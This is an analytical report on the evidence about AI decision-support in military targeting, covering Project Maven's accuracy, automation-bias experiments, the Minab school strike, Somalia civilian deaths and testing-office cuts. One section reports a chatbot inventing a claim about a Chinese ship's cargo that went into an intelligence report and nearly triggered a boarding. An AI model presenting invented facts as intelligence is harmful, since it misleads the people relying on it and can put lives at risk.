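There is little public evidence that commanders who use AI tools make better decisions overall, although the tools sometimes detect things that people miss and can catch simple mistakes in a plan. Most published figures concern an early step, recognising objects in images, and many are several years old. There is much less evidence about language models' advice, or about how often people notice when the software is wrong.

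### How to tell whether a decision was better

| What to check | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Correct identification | Compare the labels with what the objects really were, and count both missed targets and false ones |
| Calibrated confidence | Collect all the cases in which the software was 80 percent sure, and see whether it was right in about 80 percent of them |
| A plan that works | Have judges score plans without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them |
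| Fewer unintended deaths | Count the civilians and friendly troops killed, per strike and in total |

The result of a single decision is a poor measure of its quality because luck affects it. In the launcher example, artillery had a 63 percent chance of success and an aircraft 45 percent, so artillery was the better choice even though it would fail more than a third of the time. If two headquarters faced identical launchers and one chose artillery while the other chose an aircraft, the aircraft would succeed and the artillery fail about one time in six (0.37 × 0.45 ≈ 0.17). A fair test therefore needs many decisions and must judge each commander on what he could have known at the time.

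Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 percent certainty. One correct prediction is little evidence that the 80 percent was well calibrated. A forecaster whose "80 percent" predictions come true only half the time would still have had an even chance of getting this one right. To judge the software, we would need to see all its other predictions, including any of wars that didn't happen.

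An evaluation should count civilian deaths both per strike and in total, because the software also affects how often a headquarters strikes. If a tool halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Its defenders could reply that more strikes might shorten the war, but that claim would be very hard to test.

### How well the software recognises objects

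In the best-known comparison of Maven with people, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven's algorithms about 60 percent, according to *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article that relays figures from Bloomberg. Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. The article gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to the software and how much to the pictures being harder to interpret.

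Other early accuracy figures vary widely. In December 2017 the Project Maven team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to look for people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. A week into the trial it was about 80 percent accurate, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that at about the same time special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some use out of it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

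These figures may not measure the same thing, because "accuracy" can mean the share of real targets the software finds or the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose there are 100 tanks in a set of images and the software draws 150 boxes, 60 around tanks and 90 around barns and lorries. It has found 60 percent of the tanks, but only 40 percent of its boxes are correct. A commander who fears an attack will worry most about the missed tanks, but the false detections could lead to strikes on people in the barns and lorries.

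Software that is often wrong does less harm if it reports low confidence in uncertain results, because the analyst then knows to check them. By contrast, Major General Simpson said a targeting algorithm in an older US Air Force experiment was accurate "maybe about 25% of the time" and was "confidently wrong", according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. The article attributes the errors to poor training and a narrow set of example images.

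More varied examples can fix much of this, but only until conditions change, such as when leaves fall, crews weld cages onto their vehicles, or the fighting in Ukraine moves from farmland into a city. Engineers then have to retrain the model on new pictures that people have labelled. The NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling images, probably over several years.

The NGA now makes a much stronger claim for Maven. Its undated web page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, lists among the programme's successes improving the models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". If that were true of tanks in all conditions, the gap from 2024 would have closed. But the NGA gives no figures and does not name the objects, the weather or the people it compared the models with. It also makes the models, so it is assessing its own work. It has started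 a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models for robustness and reliability, and publishing some of those results would help to settle whether the models perform as well as people.

### A chatbot, a cargo ship and a false report

A language model can invent a fact, which is a different error from a recognition model mislabelling a real object. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report falsely said that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim had come from a chatbot. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes this account to a CNN report of 18 September, which cited four anonymous sources.

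Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* (2026) reports that an analyst at the special operations command for the Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret intercepted signals with open sources and reached a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

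The standard format probably made the error harder to spot, because the report looked like any other and didn't disclose that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

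Officials caught this mistake, so the case also supports trust in human review. But they caught it very late, and the analyst, who was best placed to check the manifest, had missed it. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. We don't know how many such reports were never checked a second time.

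The wording of a question can also change a language model's answer. An officer who asks "What is on this manifest?" will probably get a list. If he asks "Which items on this manifest could be used in a nuclear programme?", the wording suggests that some could be, and the model may name an ordinary pump or valve. No public record shows what the analyst typed. A staff could test for this by asking the same question in ten different ways and comparing the answers. Disagreement would be a useful warning, although all ten answers could share the same error.

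### Can a language model write a plan that works?

Plans are harder to score than labels because several different plans may be good and nobody can try them all in a real war. The published results so far are mixed. In the US Air Force's DASH experiment, the best AI tool made fewer errors than military professionals, while experts at a PLA academy found that one of DeepSeek's models sometimes gave unstable or overly aggressive advice. The Air Force result mostly concerns whether a plan is feasible, while the Chinese criticism concerns judgement. A tool could produce feasible plans and still show poor judgement, for example by allowing enough fuel for an airstrike but choosing the wrong bridge to attack.

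Long plans are also harder to get right. If a program gets each step of a 50-step plan right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole plan has about a 61 percent chance of being free of errors. At 98 percent per step, the chance falls to 36 percent. A high score on single questions is therefore weak evidence about a complete plan. This does not show that people plan better, because human staffs also make mistakes, and many mistakes do no harm.

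Ordinary software can check some steps in an AI's plan, such as whether a convoy can cover the distance in the time allowed, but it cannot easily check whether the enemy will defend a river or fall back from it. In 2023, analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project told Breaking Defense that at least one well-trained person should always check an AI's plan before anyone acts on it. That advice still seems right, but the check works only if the person finds the mistakes.

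### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how far people follow a machine's advice. The participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's.

Participants first did five practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten real rounds, something hid some or all of the aircraft's features, and participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right. They described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still undergoing it.

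Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. This figure understates the advisers' influence, because participants had no reason to change an answer the adviser agreed with. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the adviser would have disagreed with the participant about half the time. If participants also changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they would have done so in about 46 percent of disagreements.

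Deferring to the advice was not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected by chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The experiment measures how much people rely on advice, and only part of that reliance is automation bias.

#### A little knowledge

The researchers also scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. When the advice came from an AI, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answers. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI trust it too much because they have not yet learned its limits.

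At least among participants who had done badly in practice, those with the most AI background also used the advice better. When they changed an answer, they corrected a mistake nearly 70 percent of the time and created one the rest of the time. Only about half of the changes made by those with little AI background were corrections, so on average the advice didn't help them.

Participants with perfect practice scores on the task followed a well-tested AI about 20 percent of the time and one still in testing 16 percent of the time. Those with low scores followed both at about the same rate, which fits the earlier concern about inexperienced PLA officers.

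#### From the public to officers

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for military personnel because junior personnel, rather than senior leaders, identify aircraft. A military analyst, however, does this work every day and knows that people may die if he is wrong, which could make him more careful than someone answering a survey. But seeing the software get thousands of labels right could make him less careful.

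The experiment may understate the effect in a headquarters, because its participants had to answer before they saw any advice. A Maven user sees the yellow box and its label immediately, so he may never form his own opinion. An officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. His earlier results support this only at high levels of knowledge and experience. The Army's eight-hour Maven course could leave some operators close to the level of knowledge at which the bias is strongest, but this is speculation because the earlier research measured general background in AI, not military training.

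### Interface, training and time

Automation bias has contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people, after the system failed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, including an established habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita studied air defence in the US Army and Navy, along with accidents involving Tesla cars and airliners, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and that better training, design and procedures can reduce it.

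In the aircraft experiment, describing the AI as well tested made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers. They were 3.5 points more likely to do so in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and worse pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A seven-second limit is also a different kind of pressure from a night shift with several hundred targets in the queue.

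Maven's growing output makes that queue longer. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and about 5,000 with them. She thinks the pace is eroding people's ability to verify what they see. Twenty people working for eight hours could spend nearly ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but less than two minutes on each of 5,000. If 2 percent of targets were wrong at either speed, the number of wrong targets would rise from 20 a day to 100.

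Better software can leave fewer errors even if its users pay less attention. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 labels are wrong and a careful analyst catches eight errors in ten. Then 20 errors get through. If the software improves until only 1 percent are wrong, but the analyst trusts it so much that he catches only two errors in ten, eight get through. His inattention would do far more damage if the war moved to a snowy region and the software suddenly got much worse.

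It could help to have analysts say what they see in an image before the screen shows the software's label. This would take longer, so a headquarters might reserve it for uncertain labels or targets near civilians. Instructors could also put known mistakes into training exercises and count how many each operator catches, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with images of fake bombs.

Training could target the same problem. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on AI and nuclear targeting, recommends exercises in which commanders question the software's conclusions and learn where it tends to fail. It offers no data on whether such exercises work. They could also teach too much doubt, and an officer who rejects every warning gets no benefit from the correct ones.

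### The case for the tools

Defenders of the tools point out that people miss a lot. The soldiers who identified tanks 84 percent of the time still got about one in six wrong. During one American raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the people watching the video had seen. Algorithms also do not get tired, and fatigue is a common cause of error in tedious work such as watching drone footage.

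Merging many sources can also expose contradictions. After the US military began using Palantir's data platform in Afghanistan in 2011, the combined records showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Each raid may have seemed reasonable to the unit that carried it out. In the launcher example, a week-old report that the shed stores farm machinery should make an analyst look again at the yellow box, but only if the software shows him both. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgement because people validate the AI's labels in the same interface, but it offers no test of this claim.

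Some Maven veterans claim that AI would have prevented specific mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the victims would be alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Both could be right, but nobody has published a test of an algorithm on the footage from these cases. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives without specifying how.

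How many tanks a headquarters finds depends heavily on how it combines people and software. If the 2024 figures are the shares of tanks that each would find, an analyst would miss 16 percent and Maven 40 percent. If an analyst and Maven both searched every image and their misses were independent, together they would miss 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4 percent of the tanks and find almost 94 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because camouflage and snow hide a tank from both.

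An analyst who looks only at the boxes Maven has drawn can find at most 60 percent of the tanks, fewer than the analyst would find alone. Officials who say that people check the AI's output are usually describing this arrangement. The analyst can reject false targets but won't find the ones Maven missed. Still, finding 60 percent of the tanks in video that nobody would otherwise have watched is a clear improvement. The case for the tools is strongest there, and weaker when the software replaces careful work that people were already doing.

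### Who checks the tools

In 1983, the U.S. Congress created the independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports each year on whether new military systems work in realistic conditions. The office has had much less capacity to do this since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon's operational testing office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). His order cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that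 authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025.

GAO found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing even of those 173. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports gaps in expertise in fields such as electronic warfare. It also reports that some programmes left the list because officials decided they no longer needed oversight. Others left because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the shorter list does not mean that 92 active systems lost oversight.

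Hegseth defended the wider policy in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Troops who wait years for a useful tool are also at risk, and engineers can fix software much faster than a ship's hull. But somebody has to find the fault first, and a wrong recommendation that looks reasonable may leave no sign that anything failed.

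DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes, though it has entries for older command systems in both groups. GAO asked whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee programmes outside the "major" acquisition category. The answer could determine whether Maven and similar software get an independent test.

Testing AI is difficult even with enough staff. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's research and engineering office (USD(R&E)), describes the necessary methods and tools as still emerging while the models keep changing. Test results for Maven with Claude may be of little use in judging Maven with Claude's replacement. DOT&E has written that dedicated operational tests alone cannot cover the complexity of AI, so it wants to use data from a system's whole life, including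 the contractor's own tests. That would provide far more data, but a smaller share of it would be independent.

The office also plans to measure how systems affect their users, and notes that surveys are often the only way to study workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys would be a poor way to study automation bias, because an analyst who has accepted a wrong label doesn't know it. Testers would have to compare analysts' choices with the correct answers.

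China and Russia publish no comparable reports. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, relies mainly on articles, patents, academic papers and procurement records, which rarely show how often a tool is wrong in use. The most candid Chinese evidence comes from the PLA researchers who published DeepSeek's faults. Russia's defence ministry has a database of drone video and strike results that could supply error rates, but no one outside the ministry is allowed to see it.

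## What has use in war shown?

American forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, when they struck hundreds of targets a day for more than five weeks. On the first day they hit a school, and Pentagon investigators reportedly concluded that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes. It is hard to tell how much Maven contributed to the campaign's pace or its mistakes, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

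The United States has a much fuller public record of using AI decision support in war than China or Russia. Russian crews use Glaz/Groza in combat every day, but Russia has published no strike records that outsiders could check. American forces had Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia from December 2017 but said little about them for years. According to Airwars, which records civilian harm, they first spoke publicly about particular strikes in February 2024, after an attack on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped to find the targets. An American general called the war in Ukraine a "laboratory" for Maven, but NDTV reports that the version on trial there lacked functions such as precise targeting data.

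### More than 13,000 targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Terrill reports that, according to Defense Department officials, the military used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Klare cites the White House's count of 8 April, which was more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

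If we take these round figures literally, the pace fell from 1,000 targets on the first day to about 330 a day over the next three, then stayed near 320 a day for five weeks. The real drop may have been smaller, because the 96-hour figure may cover only the targets for which staff used Maven. Still, the early peak suggests that planners had prepared much of the first day's list in advance. If they had needed to find every target with new software, they would more likely have started slowly and sped up.

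Some of that list was years old, because the US military kept database entries on Iranian military sites. The White House total also includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, where factories are fixed sites. But officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left planners less time to finalise the targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

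The officials' claim about the 2,000 targets is ambiguous because "identify" can describe very different work. Maven might find a missile launcher in new drone video, which would give commanders new information. Or it might retrieve a naval base from an old database and match it with a weapon, which would mainly save staff time. The Pentagon has not published how many targets were of each kind.

The role of Claude, the language model then inside Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces struck about that many, so someone may have confused targets suggested with targets hit. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both descriptions could be true if officials count a point of interest as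 a suggested target.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school. According to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, so the school was one of several buildings hit.

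President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he did not know enough about the attack. By 11 March a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible, according to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, citing a New York Times report. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. But as of June the government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base, according to Airwars (2026).

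In October, sources told Bloomberg that the Pentagon planned to hold back its report on the Iran school strike until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that members of both chambers of Congress want to use the annual defence policy bill to force the report's release.

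#### How many people died

The most detailed count comes from Minab's prosecutor, who gave a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 students, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the students, although news reports often describe the school as a girls' school.

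Other counts range from just over 150 to more than 180. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media for the highest count.

| Who counted | Deaths | Details | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers | Straight Arrow News |
| The New York Times, March | 175 | Mostly children and staff | TRT World |
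| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 | Livingstone |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | Mostly children; at least 95 others wounded | Airwars |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 students | DeCamp |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 children | Straight Arrow News |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 children | The Straits Times |

The later counts mostly fall between 150 and 157, so the earlier ones were probably too high. The number 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children alone. One report may have confused the two, which would explain much of the highest figure.

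#### How a school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school building and the base shared a compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and assembly areas, according to *Minab School Strike*, The Free Press Journal's summary of Bloomberg's investigation. The school's public website had also been online for years.

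An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but the note went into a separate system. The main targeting database continued to list the building as an IRGC facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated data, and Central Command officers used it to generate the strike coordinates. The New York Times reported that the agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy. That may help explain why nobody updated the entry for a naval site.

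Targeting officials also relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and reportedly did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the paint and the football field that commercial satellites had recorded a year earlier. The imagery may have been older than reported, or too poor to show them.

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting databases carried warnings that some Iranian entries were out of date and needed review. Three sources said senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school. Straight Arrow News reported that American officials neither confirmed nor denied the account. Commanders could not have learned from such a warning that the building was now a school, but they might have learned it from the analyst's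 note.

There were also fewer people to check for civilians. The Pentagon once had about 200 staff working to prevent and assess civilian harm, and the administration eliminated around 90 percent of that work, according to former personnel interviewed by ProPublica. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a few posts. Officials involved in the inquiry said these cuts were among the causes.

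In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes by launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report covered Minab and a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The United States denies the mission's claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

#### The evidence about AI

The strongest evidence against AI in this case concerns how people used it. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff took the lack of a warning to mean the data were sound, rather than accepting a wrong answer from the software.

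This finding comes from anonymous officials, and outsiders cannot check it against the Pentagon's unpublished report. It also seems to conflict with CNN's account, in which the databases did contain warnings. The staff who prepared the targets may not have seen those warnings in Maven, or may have seen them and assumed that the software had since resolved the problem, but published accounts do not settle this.

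No public evidence shows that an algorithm chose the school. In March, while investigators were still examining that possibility, Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, said nobody could yet rule out that an AI had mistaken the school for a military target. According to later findings, an outdated database entry would have been enough to cause the strike without any such mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls the early speculation about AI wrong. This seems right about the source of the bad data, but people may have checked the data less carefully because they trusted the software.

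Lawfare blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not that process includes AI. According to The Free Press Journal, Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data. If so, Central Command's staff expected a check of the data that nobody had promised them.

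Software with access to the 2019 note, recent satellite images and the school's website could in principle have caught the error and marked the entry as doubtful. After the attack, Palantir built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using a tool designed for this job is better than assuming Maven already does it, but staff could come to trust the new tool too much as well. Central Command could test the tool by planting outdated entries and counting how many it flags.

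### Somalia before and after Maven

One error cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. To investigate, Airwars compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's arrival, in a study published on 18 November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes the arrival date, December 2017, from Manson's book on the programme. The software went to Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike and the changes, which are calculated from those figures.

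| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Share of strikes with civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

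The rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, but the government was also loosening its rules on strikes. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The looser rules applied for about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived and all of the 24 months after. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

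A fairer comparison would use only strikes made under the looser rules, comparing those from March to December 2017 with later ones. But those nine months would provide few cases, and even the full study has fairly few, about nine in 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 in 153 (one in five). By a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time if the risk per strike had not changed.

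The use of Maven in individual strikes is secret, so the study cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. Some of the later strikes may not have used Maven, because special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. According to Manson, Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, though she does not appear to give that figure for Somalia. The models may have done better there, because the programme had trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

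The number of dead is disputed. An older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates that American actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians from 2007 onwards, while US forces confirmed only five deaths. The minimum counts in the new study total 104 for just four years, more than the older page's low estimate of 91 for the whole period. Airwars must have used newer data or included incidents that the older estimate left out.

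The Intercept, which published the study jointly with Airwars, gave it the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is accurate about the timing, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. In the text, Shabibi makes the more careful claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and he writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample of cases. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The study does not support that claim, but it does not disprove it either, because civilian deaths might have risen even more without Maven.

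### A vehicle near Barisha

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is unusually clear. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven's algorithm detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

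According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying a farm worker named Barakat, whose friends were driving him home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

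If this account is right, the algorithm detected a real vehicle, as intended, and a test of Maven's accuracy would have scored the detection as correct. The mistake was to treat the people inside as a threat, and nothing in the published account suggests that the software classified them as one. Without Maven, though, the observers might never have noticed the vehicle. A tool that finds more objects gives commanders more chances both to attack enemies they would have missed and to misjudge civilians.

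### One percent of 13,000

A headquarters that strikes more targets will hit more wrong ones, even if each decision is just as accurate. The Pentagon has not published an error rate, but as an illustration, if 1 percent of the 13,000 targets in Iran were not what the military believed them to be, 130 would have been wrong. A slower headquarters that struck 1,300 targets with the same accuracy would hit 13 wrong ones.

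The faster headquarters would have to reduce its error rate to 0.1 percent to hit only 13 wrong targets in 13,000 strikes. Even a rate of 0.01 percent would not rule out another mistaken strike like the one at Minab. If errors were independent, a campaign of that size would still have a 73 percent chance of hitting at least one wrong target.

When many targets come from the same neglected database, their errors are not independent. CNN's sources described warnings on a number of Iranian entries, so the school's entry was probably not the only one that nobody had updated. Because the errors shared a source, Central Command could have removed many of them at once by comparing every old entry with a recent satellite image.

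If one person spent ten minutes on such a check for each of the first day's 1,000 targets, the work would take about 21 eight-hour days. Ten people could finish it in just over two. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which was cut from ten people to one, did not necessarily review every target, but the example shows how much that cut could matter when the list grows.

Most wrong targets would not be schools, and some would be empty buildings. In this example the faster headquarters also hits nearly 11,600 more correct targets than the slower one. Whether those additional hits justify 117 more mistakes depends partly on what the hits achieve.

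### What target counts leave out

The number of targets struck does not measure how much a campaign weakened the enemy. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in Iran, but the number would be the same if Iranian commanders had already left the buildings, or if Iran had quickly repaired or replaced what it lost.

The number of targets struck in the first days of the war is weak evidence of what the strikes achieved. While American forces were striking their first 2,000 targets, Iran was bombarding their bases. Army investigators called the assault in the opening hours "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II", according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Most of the Iranian weapons failed to get through, but on 1 March an undetected drone killed six American soldiers at a command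 post in Kuwait. The American strikes may have prevented a much worse attack, or they may have missed the drone crews entirely, and the total of 2,000 is consistent with either.

The deaths in Kuwait also show that information does not help unless someone acts on it. Soldiers from the post said they had seen intelligence before the war that it was on an Iranian target list. They also said nobody had fortified it against attack drones. The Army's investigators concluded that commanders had made every effort to prevent casualties, but some survivors and bereaved families dispute this.

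To judge the campaign's effect, we would need to know how many missiles and drones Iran could still launch each week, and how many it could have launched without the strikes. To credit Maven with any of the difference, we would also need to know what the same forces would have hit without it.

In Somalia the number of strikes has also been a poor guide to progress. The United States has carried out 190 strikes there since Trump returned to office, compared with 51 under Biden, according to Al Jazeera, citing a Guardian investigation. Al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, still controls large parts of the country, and in 2025 its fighters came within 40 kilometres of the capital. Some analysts call the conflict a strategic stalemate that the air strikes have failed to break.

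## Could faster decisions on both sides make a crisis more dangerous?

Faster tools could make a crisis more dangerous if they help each side prepare an attack sooner, because the other side then has less time to check whether an attack is really coming. The evidence is mostly reasoning and simulation, since there is no public record of such tools bringing two nuclear powers closer to war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research centre, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking.

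### How speed on one side takes time from the other

Suppose two countries in a crisis each fear that the other will attack first. Each buys software that speeds up its headquarters so it can respond quickly. But a headquarters that responds faster can usually attack faster too. One country notices this and spends less time deliberating. Its rival now faces an opponent who may act in a hurry, which gives it a reason to hurry as well.

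If both countries speed up, each can end up with less time to check a warning, as a simplified example with made-up figures shows. Each country needs 60 minutes to prepare an attack, and the other sees the preparations begin. Each also needs 20 minutes to move its own missiles out of danger, so a country that sees something suspicious has 40 minutes to find out what it is. If new software halves both times, to 30 and 10 minutes, the country has only 20 minutes to find out.

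| Minutes each country has to check a warning | B keeps its old tools | B uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its old tools | A 40, B 40 | A 10, B 50 |
| A uses the software | A 50, B 10 | A 20, B 20 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more time by using the software, whatever the other does, but when both use it, each has 20 minutes instead of the 40 it would have if neither did.

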